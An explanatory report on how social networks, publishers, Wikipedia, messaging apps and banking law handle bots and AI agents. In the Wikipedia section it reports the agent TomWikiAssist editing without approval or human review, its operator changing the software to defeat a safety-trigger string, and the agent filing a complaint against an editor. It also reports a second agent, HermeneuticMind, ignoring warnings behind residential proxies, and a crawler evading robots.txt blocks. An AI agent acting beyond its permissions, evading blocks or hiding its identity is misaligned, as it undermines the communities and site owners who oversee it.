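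LinkedIn took a similar approach to AI-written comments in November 2026. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the network's software now ranks suspected AI comments lower but doesn't remove them. LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that views of "slop comments" fell by more than 20% in tests. This is one of the few effects any network has measured, but up to four-fifths of the views remain, and the figure probably excludes AI comments that LinkedIn's classifier doesn't recognize. The lower ranking has little to do with who runs an account, since a member can paste in an AI comment by hand.

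X is testing labels for AI-made posts that explain why its software flagged each one. The explanation gives the poster something specific to dispute, and X hopes to use those disputes to improve its detector, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. A label is a milder penalty than a suspension, so labeling a post by mistake does less harm.

### Rate limits and separate networks

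X's rules for bots limit contact with strangers more than they limit posting. A bot may reply only once per interaction, must stop when asked, and cannot like posts. In February 2026, X changed its API so that a program can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the program's account, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). These rules stop a bot from searching for a keyword and replying to everyone who uses it, and X can apply them without judging whether a language model wrote the text.

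Many Reddit communities restrict newcomers by requiring a minimum account age or a minimum "karma", the score a user earns from other people's votes. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit wants communities to rely less on these thresholds, which it calls "invisible barriers" to new users, and expects better detection of misuse to replace them. The thresholds keep out honest newcomers, but they also force a spammer who opens 1,000 accounts to wait for all of them to qualify. If Reddit's detectors miss more agents than it expects, removing the thresholds will make spamming from many accounts easier.

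A separate network like Moltbook gives agents somewhere to post without filling human discussions, but it doesn't stop them from joining human networks.

### How X looks for undeclared bots

Rules on labels and interfaces don't stop operators who ignore them. In February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb's paraphrase, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, warned that X could suspend any account without a human tapping on the screen, along with associated accounts. Taken literally, this would ban the labelled bots that X's written rules allow. The written rules are the better guide to what a developer may do, but the warning shows what X tries to detect.

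In October X added a liveness check for accounts its systems suspect. Liveness detection tests whether a living person, and not, for example, a photograph, is physically at the sensor (Rijo, *Explaining liveness detection*, 2026). The user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint scans (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera. A wave reveals less about the user than a selfie does, but it gives X less to examine if someone submits an AI-generated video.

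Reddit has a similar check, but Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that it applies only in "rare" cases, when an account shows signs of automated posting. The user can pass with Face ID or a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces a password and is usually stored on a phone. Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman argues that a passkey "just proves there's a person there", as quoted by 9to5Mac, because someone must touch or look at the device. But software can imitate a device, so Reddit would need evidence from the manufacturer that the key came from real hardware.

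None of these checks stops one person from running many accounts. The operator of 40 fake neighbour accounts could pass the check for each one with the same thumbprint.

### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is meant to close that gap. Researchers had discussed it for years, but the version that now dominates debates about AI comes from a 2024 paper on personhood credentials by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues. They proposed a credential that shows a website that its holder is a real person without showing which person. It relies on the fact that an AI system can't turn up at an office. It works like this:

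1. A person applies to an issuer, which could be a government, a bank or another organization. The issuer checks that the applicant is a living person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, *s*, and keeps it. The issuer adds a matching public code to its list of valid credentials.
3. When a social network asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that its secret matches some code on the list. The network learns that the credential is valid but not which one it is.
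4. The phone also calculates a pseudonym, *p* = *f*(*s*, *n*), where *n* is the network's name and *f* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on Reddit, so Reddit can refuse a second account. The pseudonym on X is different, and the two companies can't match them.

Adler and colleagues want this privacy to hold even if the issuer and the networks share their records. The issuer may know who applied, but it shouldn't be able to find out which accounts that person opened.

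The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so if a network accepts five issuers, one person can get up to five credentials and open an account with each. The operator of the 40 neighbours would then need credentials from at least eight people, which is much harder than writing a script but still possible for a political campaign.

A network could also use the credential to admit agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use it to vouch for AI assistants that act for them. A person might then have one account of their own and one labelled agent account, which would limit the number of agents without banning them.

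The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which was already operating when the 2024 paper appeared. A spherical camera scans a person's iris, and the system compares a code from the scan with earlier codes to prevent anyone from registering twice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded World ID, so he has a stake both in a leading maker of AI agents and in a product for telling people and agents apart. Engadget reported in March 2026 that Reddit was considering World ID, while Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists it among the methods that Reddit would accept.

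What X and Reddit have introduced themselves falls well short of the 2024 proposal.

| Check | Shows that a person is present | Limits accounts per person | Keeps the person's face and name from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID, Touch ID or passkey (X and Reddit) | Yes, if the device is genuine | No | Yes |
| Selfie video (X) | Yes, unless someone fakes the video | Only if X compares faces across accounts | No, X receives the face |
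| Personhood credential | Mainly when the issuer grants it | Yes, for each issuer | Yes |

### Exclusion, surveillance and rented credentials

Any such check will exclude some people. They may have no recent phone or identity document, live far from an issuer, or have a disability that makes a face scan difficult. Reddit checks only suspicious accounts, which spares most users. But those it checks may include people whose assistive software makes them look automated, and they may also have the most trouble passing. Offering a choice of methods helps more. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, users who decline facial recognition in a video selfie check may get a manual review or another way to confirm who they are.

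Having several issuers would make exclusion less likely, because someone refused by one could try another. But each extra issuer raises the number of accounts one person can open. A network has to weigh the risk of exclusion against the risk of duplicate accounts, and a local discussion group might reasonably accept more duplicates than a site that runs votes.

Surveillance is a more serious worry for people who need anonymity, such as workers who post about their employers. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit plans to verify people without asking for their real-world identity. Huffman has said that the internet needs systems in which "your account information, usage data, and identity never mix". Face ID fits this aim because the phone compares the face and doesn't send it to Reddit. Meta does the comparison itself, but says it deletes the numerical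 description of the face afterward.

The cryptography in a personhood credential protects the link between a person and an account, but not the issuer's records of who applied. World ID's collection of iris data has already led to orders from authorities. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection agency told the company behind it to stop scanning people, and in 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete data it had collected in Kenya. A government that issues credentials could also refuse or revoke them to silence critics. Adler and colleagues recognize this danger and favour having more than one issuer.

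People can also sell or rent out their credentials. An operator who paid 40 people $20 each could run the fake neighbours for $800. Issuers can make credentials expire or require periodic face scans, so the operator must keep finding and paying the same people. More frequent scans make renting harder but increase the burden on everyone else. Credentials therefore mostly limit scale, because a determined operator could still run 40 accounts but might find 40,000 very expensive.

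### A real person may not have written the post

Even a perfect check for a human user shows only that a person exists, not that they wrote or read a given post. For example, a user can pass X's liveness check in the morning and let an agent post all day.

A network could require a touch before every post, but this wouldn't prove that a person wrote the post either. If each of the 40 fake neighbours posted ten times a day and each check took five seconds, one operator with the right devices could approve all 400 posts in about 33 minutes a day. The Zurich researchers would have passed easily, since one of them reviewed every AI-written comment before it appeared. Frequent checks would mainly stop operators who run thousands of accounts or want to post without any manual work.

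This limit matters less when the harm comes from the number of accounts. Readers who see 40 accounts opposing a bus lane can be more confident that 40 people are behind them, even if a model wrote every post. The limit matters more for a single persuasive account whose owner hides the use of AI. A signed agent identity can help when the agent's maker cooperates, but a signature can't show that a person copied text from a chatbot.

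### Removal counts without error rates

X and Reddit publish large removal counts without error rates. In April 2026, Bier said that X was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). That pace would amount to about 300,000 a day, though X may not have sustained it. Shopifreaks reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. These counts include old-fashioned spam, so they don't show how many AI agents either network has found.

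In July X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Bier said most were posting about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from AI companies, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months. Bier said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, while such problems used to last for months. The faster response is probably an improvement, but the spammer's persistence suggests that posting was still profitable.

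The evidence on mistakes is mostly anecdotal. One user told Bier that X had wrongly flagged their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after an appeal. PiunikaWeb collected worse complaints from users, including some who said that X rejected their appeals instantly or emailed them that their accounts were restored when they still couldn't get in. One user said X had suspended their account, which had 249,000 followers, for more than four months. People are more likely to post when they have a grievance, so these stories don't show how often X makes mistakes.

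Social networks probably suspend some people by mistake. In *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, a study of repetitive posting on Reddit, Graham and Carlon (2026) point out that people also post in bot-like ways by hand. If 1% of Reddit's daily account removals were mistakes, 1,000 people would lose an account every day. The share of suspensions that a network reverses on appeal would understate the error rate, because many people give up or open a new account. To get a better estimate, X or Reddit could have staff review a random sample of suspended accounts and publish how many belonged to people who had broken no rule.

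## How have platforms governed earlier bots?

Websites had automated visitors long before language models existed. They have asked crawlers to stay off certain pages, made people get approval before running a bot, and given bots their own accounts with narrower powers. Each approach worked for years under conditions that AI agents don't always meet.

### Robots.txt began as a polite request

Robots.txt dates from 1994, when Martijn Koster, who ran an early index of the web, developed it with other people on a mailing list about crawlers. Some crawlers were sending requests faster than small servers could handle, and others triggered actions by accident. Brewster Kahle was involved when robots.txt started and later founded the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Kahle (2025) mentions robots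 that moved the cameras on websites for watching coffee pots, and robots that modified mailing lists. Although people now associate the file with copying, its early uses included preventing what are now called state-changing actions.

The robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on the website. It names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to mean all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site they should not visit. A cooperative crawler fetches the file first, finds the rules that apply to it and skips those pages.

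The IETF didn't publish a formal standard for robots.txt until September 2022. Koster wrote it with three engineers from Google. Under the standard, a crawler may fetch anything if the robots.txt file doesn't exist, but must treat the whole site as off limits if a server error prevents it from getting the file. The standard also warns that the rules are not a form of access authorization, so a site that needs to protect something has to use a password or a similar barrier.

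Search engines had good reasons to comply. They lost little by skipping a few pages. They also identified their crawlers accurately, so a site could notice a violation and block them. Most importantly, they sent visitors to the sites they crawled, so both sides benefited from staying on good terms. The system required a small number of recognizable crawlers, and it required both their operators and the site owners to want repeat visits.

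Even then, a robots.txt file was often a poor record of what a site's owner wanted. Kahle describes a deputy librarian at the Library of Congress who wanted to let crawlers access a public-domain collection but couldn't get an exclusion removed from the library's own website. Technical staff often add a rule to fix a temporary problem and never remove it. On sites that host many people's pages, the file also lets the platform decide for all of them. Kahle runs a large crawler, so he has an interest in keeping the rules voluntary, and the Internet Archive stopped following robots.txt on some US government sites in the 2010s. But his example shows why an agent can't assume that a robots.txt file reflects a considered policy.

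### How well do AI crawlers comply?

AI companies weakened the exchange of pages for visitors that had kept search engines cooperative. In June 2025, Cloudflare reported that Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. A publisher that gets one visitor for tens of thousands of fetched pages loses almost no traffic by refusing the crawler.

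Publishers first tried the old method, robots.txt. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied a large collection of web text used for AI training. They found that robots.txt rules had come to restrict about 5% of the text, and more than 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Most of this change happened within a year.

Crawlers' compliance with robots.txt has been mixed. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that 3.3% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024, and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Researchers at Duke University observed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while changing the rules in robots.txt. Bots complied less when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Pattison and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still say that most scrapers respect robots.txt,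 although they name PerplexityBot among the early AI agents that did not. These findings are compatible, because a few busy bots can account for most of the violations.

Such figures probably overstate compliance, since a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser doesn't appear under its own name. Cloudflare tested for this in August 2025. It registered new web domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away. It then asked Perplexity's search service about the contents and got detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, an undeclared one that looked like Chrome on a Mac fetched pages instead. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

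Perplexity disputed that some of the traffic was its own. It also argued that software that fetches a page when a user asks about it is that user's assistant, not a crawler. Google takes a similar view of its user-triggered tools, which generally ignore robots.txt. OpenAI changed its documentation in December 2025 to say that robots.txt rules may not apply when a user starts the visit. So a visit counted as a violation may follow the company's stated policy.

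This argument is good for an agent that opens one article its user could have opened by hand, but weaker for one that reads a hundred hotel pages to answer one question, because its load and copying resemble a crawler's. It also doesn't justify hiding the agent's identity, since a user's assistant can give its real name. The 2022 standard covers "automatic clients known as crawlers" but doesn't define when an assistant becomes one. Permission manifests are partly meant to fill this gap.

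### Publishers move from asking to blocking

A server can refuse a request whether or not the visitor has read robots.txt. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on websites that newly joined its service, unless the owner allowed them. The large publishers Reuters and Time now also block AI bots by default and admit only crawlers on an approved list, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026).

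Default blocking saves a publisher from learning the name of each new crawler, but it also turns away crawlers the publisher has never considered, including useful ones. *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Reddit have limited or blocked the Internet Archive's access, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, a press review in Wikipedia's own newspaper (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026). The publishers worry that AI companies will copy their articles from the Archive instead. Mark Graham, who directs the Archive's Wayback Machine, calls this fear understandable but unfounded, and says the Archive works to prevent such scraping.

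Wikipedia's readers are among those who lose access. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles preserved at the Archive, in 249 languages, according to Archive staff figures published by EFF. If a newspaper later changes or deletes an article, the archived copy may be the only way to check what it originally said. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archiving, told Nieman Lab that "the good guys are collateral damage". *The Guardian* and the Archive are now working on a narrower arrangement.

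An approved list still depends on recognizing who is asking. Wikimedia, the organization that hosts Wikipedia, has warned in a presentation that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot" and that measures against one badly behaved bot can affect everyone who reuses its content. Its licence allows copying, so it can't object to that, but it asks heavy users to pay for a service designed for them because "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". That service can work for crawlers that only collect text, but it does little for an agent designed to edit pages.

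### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia has allowed bots to edit since 2002. One of the first turned census data into short articles about most American towns. Bots can edit much faster than people, and other editors look less closely at each of their edits, so Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval before a bot makes changes outside its operator's own pages or limited tests. The process on the English Wikipedia works like this:

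1. The operator opens a separate account for the bot. Its name should make clear that the account is automated, usually by ending in "Bot", and its page must prominently identify the operator's account.
2. The operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done. Operators should be editors in good standing with experience of that kind of work.
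3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, typically allows a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. If the trial goes well and the community agrees, the group approves that task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
5. A bureaucrat, a volunteer who can change accounts' rights, gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes.
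6. Many bots have a stop button on their page for other editors to use if something goes wrong. The policy recommends such a control but doesn't require it. Administrators can also block the account.

Wikipedia's *User:MajavahBot* page names the bot's operator, says that the bot has approval and a bot flag, links to its tasks, and asks administrators to block it if it malfunctions. An editor who sees a strange change can quickly find out what the bot was supposed to do and whom to ask about it.

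Operators have an incentive to declare their bots. The flag lets an approved bot work faster without filling other editors' lists, while an undeclared bot risks a block that may extend to its operator. The process also depends on Wikipedia recording every edit and keeping the old version of each page, which lets editors undo most of a bot's mistakes during a trial. A bank that let an agent make real transfers in a trial couldn't expect to reverse the bad ones.

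The policy gives bots very little room for judgment. An unsupervised bot normally may not even correct spelling, because it could wrongly change a quotation or an unusual name. The community makes exceptions for some tasks if it accepts the error rate. ClueBot NG, for example, has used a neural network since 2010 to find and undo vandalism, and it sometimes removes an honest edit. So prior approval can work for a program that learns from data and makes mistakes, provided its task stays the same and people can measure how often it fails.

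### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several of its own. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the account's article on Long Bets a competent summary. Volunteers who review new articles still recognized the prose as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. The account soon replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, and added a notice to its user page.

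An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked the agent about its purpose. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own discussion page, and the agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. When an editor posted the string again, it had no effect. The editor later found evidence in the project's public code that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts.

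The agent then used the discussion page to file a conduct complaint against that editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and lost access to that page too. It also wrote about the case on Moltbook and on a blog. In *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent called the block fair because nobody had requested approval. It wrote that its operator had set a general direction, but that it chose the articles itself and published its edits without the operator's review. A language model's account of its own choices is weak evidence of how it made them, but the operator's absence from the discussion is consistent with the claim that no person checked the edits.

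Disclosure wasn't enough for Wikipedia's process, though it does let reviewers check the work knowing what produced it, as the earlier post *Being Flagged* (tom, 2026) argued. The policy requires a responsible person whom other editors can reach, and operators are not supposed to use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. Here the bot answered everything. It also disclosed a real-sounding name that editors couldn't easily verify, on a site with strict rules against revealing people's identities. A person who registers a bot under their own account avoids this problem.

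TomWikiAssist fell under Wikipedia's bot policy, which defines a bot by whether it needs further human decisions after launch and requires approval even for slow bots. The Wikipedian argues that the existing framework wasn't designed for an agent that edits at a human pace. That is true of detection, since speed and volume usually reveal a bot. Editors could enforce the policy in this case because volunteers read new articles and the agent admitted what it was when they asked.

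Other agents may not disclose that they are agents. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had changed a range of articles while ignoring warnings. It never identified itself as an agent, and it connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Administrators blocked it too. Since TomWikiAssist was blocked after disclosing, an operator who only wants edits to survive has little reason to disclose. Wikipedia can change that incentive only if honest operators have some chance of getting approval.

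The rule that followed governs content rather than accounts. On March 20, Wikipedia editors accepted a guideline against using large language models "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The guideline allows editors to use the models to suggest refinements to their own writing and to help with translation. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the previous version covered only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it.

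Lebleu, who proposed the content guideline, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using a language model. But the guideline applies equally to a person who pastes in one paragraph from ChatGPT. TomWikiAssist's block came about two weeks before the guideline, under the bot policy. In practice, the guideline affects what operators could get permission for their agents to do. A request to let an agent write articles would now conflict with it, while a request to let one fix broken links might not.

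In September 2026, Wikipedia added a filter for citations that may have come from AI and a warning that appears when someone pastes text containing traces of a chatbot. The warning works in the visual editor, so an agent that edits through the API wouldn't see it.

In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales says that AI isn't trustworthy enough to edit directly but could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Under this arrangement, Wikipedia would still benefit from an agent's constant reading, and a person would be responsible for each change.

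### Separate accounts on Discord and Telegram

Reviewing every bot's task takes a lot of work, and a messaging service with millions of bots can't hold a public discussion about each one. Discord and Telegram instead let almost anyone create a bot, but bot accounts can do less than people's accounts.

On Discord, a developer registers a bot and receives a token, a secret key that the bot uses to log in. The bot can join a community, which Discord calls a server, only if an administrator adds it and chooses its permissions. Discord forbids automating a personal account outside this system and may terminate accounts that do it. These "self-bots" would have a person's powers without being labeled as bots, which would defeat the purpose of having separate bot accounts.

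Telegram doesn't let a bot start a conversation with a person. The person has to message the bot first or add it to a group. Even a spammer with a thousand bots can't use them to message strangers. Telegram's servers block these messages without having to judge whether they are spam.

| | Discord | Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Who lets the bot in | An administrator of the server | The person who messages it, or someone who adds it to a group |
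| What it can read | The channels it may enter; widely used bots need Discord's approval to read most message text | In groups, by default, mainly commands and replies addressed to it |
| How people recognize it | An "App" tag beside its name | A username that normally ends in "bot" |
| How people cut it off | An administrator removes it, or the developer resets its token | A user blocks it, or the developer revokes its token |

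Suppose a transport agency runs a Discord bot that may only post train cancellations in one channel. A thief who steals its token can post false cancellations there until an administrator removes the bot or the agency resets the token. The thief can't read private channels or ban members, because Discord's servers check the bot's permissions at each request. The same limits would hold if the bot ran on a language model and someone hijacked it with planted text.

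This protection depends on the permissions people choose. If the administrator had granted the bot full control of the server to avoid setup problems, the thief could delete channels and expel members. The approach needs sensible defaults and an official interface good enough that developers don't prefer to automate a personal account.

Some networks object to AI agents even when they have separate accounts. Libera.Chat is a volunteer-run chat network that many open-source software projects use. According to its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), staff reaffirmed that they should ban agent software that could "wander", because agents had already caused trouble for the people running them. Attendees also discussed whether to require bots to identify themselves with a "bot mode", and agreed to revisit the network's policy on language models in January 2027. The objection to wandering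 is sensible for a chat network. An ordinary chat bot stays in the channels where its operator put it, and the people there know what it does, but an agent that chooses its own channels can surprise both the people in them and its owner.

### Approved access can disappear

A developer who follows all these rules still depends on the platform to keep its interface open. Several large platforms have closed theirs or raised the price, and the honest developers affected could do little about it.

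The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app that used Facebook's approved interface. In 2018 Facebook responded by restricting what data apps could collect and ending the permission that let them post to people's profiles on their behalf. The case is evidence against assuming that official interfaces are safe, because the app got the data through a permission that Facebook offered. The new restrictions also stopped apps that had done nothing wrong, including ones that people used to post to several networks at once.

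In January 2023, Twitter, now X, banned apps that competed with its own, some of which had operated for more than a decade. It then ended free access to most of its API, and many small bots shut down. New York's transit agency stopped posting live service alerts on Twitter in April 2023. Twitter restored free access for public alert services within about a week, which suggests it hadn't considered them when it set the prices.

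A price can work as a ban, as it did when Reddit began charging large apps $0.24 per 1,000 requests in 2023. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month and would have owed about $20 million a year, so its developer, Christian Selig, closed it. Thousands of Reddit communities shut temporarily in protest. Reddit exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps and moderation tools but kept the price for other large apps. It defended the charge by arguing that large AI companies shouldn't get its data for free. That argument had little to do with Apollo's users, who were reading and posting in their own accounts.

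These cases matter for proposals to move AI agents from passwords to scoped tokens. Tokens are safer for the user and the website, but they also make it easier for the website to end access or charge for it later. If a traveller's agent uses a logged-in browser, the airline has to detect the agent before it can block it, whereas it can shut off API access overnight. Developers who remember Apollo have a reason to keep their agents working through ordinary web pages, even when an API would be more secure. A platform that wants them to switch could offer notice periods and limits on price increases, but developers would have little reason to rely on these promises unless they were binding.

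### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Wikipedia's approval process depends on an operator being able to say in advance what the bot will do. Pattison and colleagues emphasize that earlier bots were mostly simple programs with a single function, while an agent can choose among options and change its approach. The traveller's agent might change a flight on Monday, dispute a hotel charge on Tuesday and look for a cheaper phone contract on Wednesday. An application listing all its future tasks would be either endless or too vague to test.

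A website can approve actions instead of tasks, as it does when it issues a scoped token. An airline, for example, doesn't need to know why the traveller wants an afternoon flight. Discord's permissions work this way: they control whether a bot may send messages, but not what the messages are about.

A trial is also a weaker guide to how an agent will behave later. A bot that repairs links does much the same thing on the thousandth page as on the tenth. An agent may behave well in a trial and then load a page with planted instructions, or be switched to a new model. TomWikiAssist's operator apparently changed its software within days. An approval process for agents would therefore need to continue after the trial, with new tests when the model changes and a quick way to suspend access.

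Earlier bots were also easier to recognize by their name, label or speed. A ban on self-bots is much harder to enforce against a delegated agent working in the customer's own browser than against a script that sends 500 messages a minute.

One rule in Wikipedia's bot policy works without identifying bots. If an account makes many edits that ignore consensus or contain errors an attentive person wouldn't make, it has to stop or it may be blocked, whether the edits came from a bot, a script or a human. A shop could treat abusive returns the same way, without deciding whether a person or a bot made them. The rule works only after some damage has occurred, so it suits edits better than bank transfers.

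The largest difference between earlier bots and agents acting for a user is whom their actions affect. A Wikipedia bot edits pages that belong to no single editor, and a Discord bot posts in a space shared with other people, so it makes sense for those communities to decide whether to allow them. When an agent changes a traveller's flight, the change mostly concerns the traveller and the airline, and the traveller is already entitled to make it. The airline can reasonably set security conditions, but it has a weaker claim than Wikipedia's editors to decide whether the task should happen at all. The older systems are therefore a good model for agent-run accounts on social networks but a poor one for agents acting in a user's private accounts.

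Wikipedia and Telegram also offer precedents for delegated agents. When an editor directs someone else's bot to make a change, Wikipedia prefers the bot to use OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to an account, so that the edit appears under the editor's account. The editor remains responsible for the edit. Since 2024, Telegram has let business users connect a bot to their personal account to answer messages for them. The owner chooses which chats the bot can enter, so a shopkeeper can let it answer customers without exposing family conversations. The bot can reply only where the other person has written within the past 24 hours, which prevents it from approaching strangers.

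## What happened when governments regulated automated access?

Wikipedia and Telegram wrote their own rules for bots, and no law required them to admit any. Since 2018, however, European law has required banks to let in software that a customer has authorized, which makes bank data the closest public precedent for AI agents acting for a user. In the United States, Congress banned using automation to evade limits on ticket purchases, and California required some bots to disclose that they are bots.

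### Budgeting apps that used the customer's password

Budgeting apps need data on their users' spending. For years, they got it by screen scraping, which means logging in to the bank with the customer's username and password and copying data from the web pages. Most relied on an aggregator, a company that maintains connections to many banks. The apps only needed to read transactions, but the password would also have let them move money.

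Banks responded much as they now respond to AI agents. In late 2015, several large American banks, including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, temporarily cut off or slowed aggregators' logins, citing security and server load. In 2019, a security change at the American bank PNC stopped many customers from linking their accounts to the payment app Venmo. PNC pointed them to Zelle, a rival service it owns with other banks.

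In Germany, the payment company Sofort logged in to customers' bank accounts to pay online shops, although the banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their codes on such services. In 2016, the German competition authority found that these terms broke competition law because they kept non-bank rivals out of the online payments market. A rule against sharing passwords can therefore unlawfully exclude competitors even if it is sensible security advice.

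### How Europe opened bank accounts to software

The European Union's second payment services directive, known as PSD2, took effect in January 2018, and its detailed security rules followed in September 2019. It gives customers the right to let a licensed company read their payment accounts or start payments from them. The process usually works like this:

1. The company applies to a national regulator. It has to show how it will protect customers' data, and it needs insurance or a similar guarantee. Companies that start payments face stricter requirements than those that only read accounts.
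2. The approved company obtains a digital certificate that states its name and role, and presents it whenever it connects to a bank.
3. The customer chooses a bank in the budgeting app and agrees to what the app may read. The app sends the customer to the bank's own website or app to log in with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone.
4. The bank issues a token, which the budgeting app uses to fetch balances and transactions. It may do this up to four times a day when the customer isn't using the app. The customer has to log in at the bank again periodically, at first every 90 days and since 2023 every 180.
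5. To start a payment, the company sends the bank the amount and the payee. The customer approves them with a code that works only for that amount and payee.

The bank may not require a contract with the company or charge for this basic access. It can refuse a particular company only if it has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. If the bank's interface for software breaks down, licensed companies may use the customer's ordinary login page, as long as they identify themselves. Regulators can exempt a bank from this last rule if its interface works well enough, which gives banks a reason to maintain it.

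The payment code in the fifth step would also help against a hijacked AI agent, because the customer would see the payee and the amount before approving. Under PSD2, the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, then recover the money from the payment company if that company was responsible. But if an agent enters the wrong amount and the customer approves it, the payment is authorized, so the customer can't count on this refund.

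Many of the companies that PSD2 was supposed to help didn't want to give up scraping. *Bank fees for data access threaten the foundations of open banking*, an opinion article in American Banker, says that European financial-technology companies published a manifesto against having to use the banks' interfaces. They feared that banks would later restrict access or charge for it. PSD2 kept access free, but the companies soon complained about obstacles. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national regulators, told banks to stop practices such as making customers prove their identity twice for one request. In 2023 the European Commission proposed replacement rules that included a list of banned obstacles, so five years of a general duty to cooperate evidently hadn't been enough. The proposed rules also included a dashboard where customers could see and withdraw every permission.

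A study for the Commission estimated that building the interfaces cost banks about €2.2 billion in one-time spending. Uptake took years even in Britain, which adopted PSD2 before leaving the EU and also ordered its nine largest banks to build a common interface. Open Banking Limited, which runs the British system, counted 13.3 million active users and 31 million payments in March 2025. Many people will therefore use secure access once it works, but the extra British order makes these figures a poor guide to what PSD2 achieved by itself.

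### The American rule that nobody enforces

Congress gave Americans a right to their financial data in 2010, in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule implementing it until October 2024. Under the rule, banks with at least $850 million in assets would have to provide 24 months of transactions free to customers and the companies those customers authorized, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). Those companies could collect the data for one year and use it only as reasonably necessary for the service the customer had requested. Banks would also need a separate interface for software. The CFPB wanted to prevent banks from using screen scraping to meet their duty, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' analysis of the 2023 draft, *CFPB Proposes Open Banking Rule Requiring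 Covered Entities to Provide Consumers Access*.

The 2024 American rule covers less than PSD2 because it gives customers a right to share data but not to have another company start payments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that banks would have to share enough information for a company to start a payment through other channels, but older rules would still govern the payment itself. A bank could follow the 2024 rule and still refuse an agent's instruction to pay a bill, which is roughly what JPMorgan and other banks did in October 2026.

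The rule also left liability for fraud losses to existing law. In August 2025, the American Bankers Association was still asking for a "robust liability regime" and an end to screen scraping, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

A Kentucky bank and two banking groups sued on the day the CFPB finished the rule. The CFPB's new leadership sided with them in May 2025 and asked the court to cancel the rule. In July the agency announced it would rewrite the rule instead. On October 29 the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the existing version until the rewrite was complete. Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the court thought the banks would probably win and that they couldn't recover what they spent on compliance in the meantime.

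Much of the argument since then has been about fees. In 2025 JPMorgan began telling financial-technology companies that it planned to charge each time they accessed a customer's data, according to Bloomberg's *US Consumer Regulator Weighs Allowing Banks to Charge Data Fees* (2025). CNBC reported that, according to an internal JPMorgan memo, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in one month and customers initiated only 13% of them. Banks say the fees help pay for the interfaces. Financial-technology groups say the fees are illegal and would reduce competition. Cost recovery is an incomplete explanation, since the Congressional Research Service notes that JPMorgan reportedly wanted the highest fees from payment companies, whose transfers can replace profitable card transactions.

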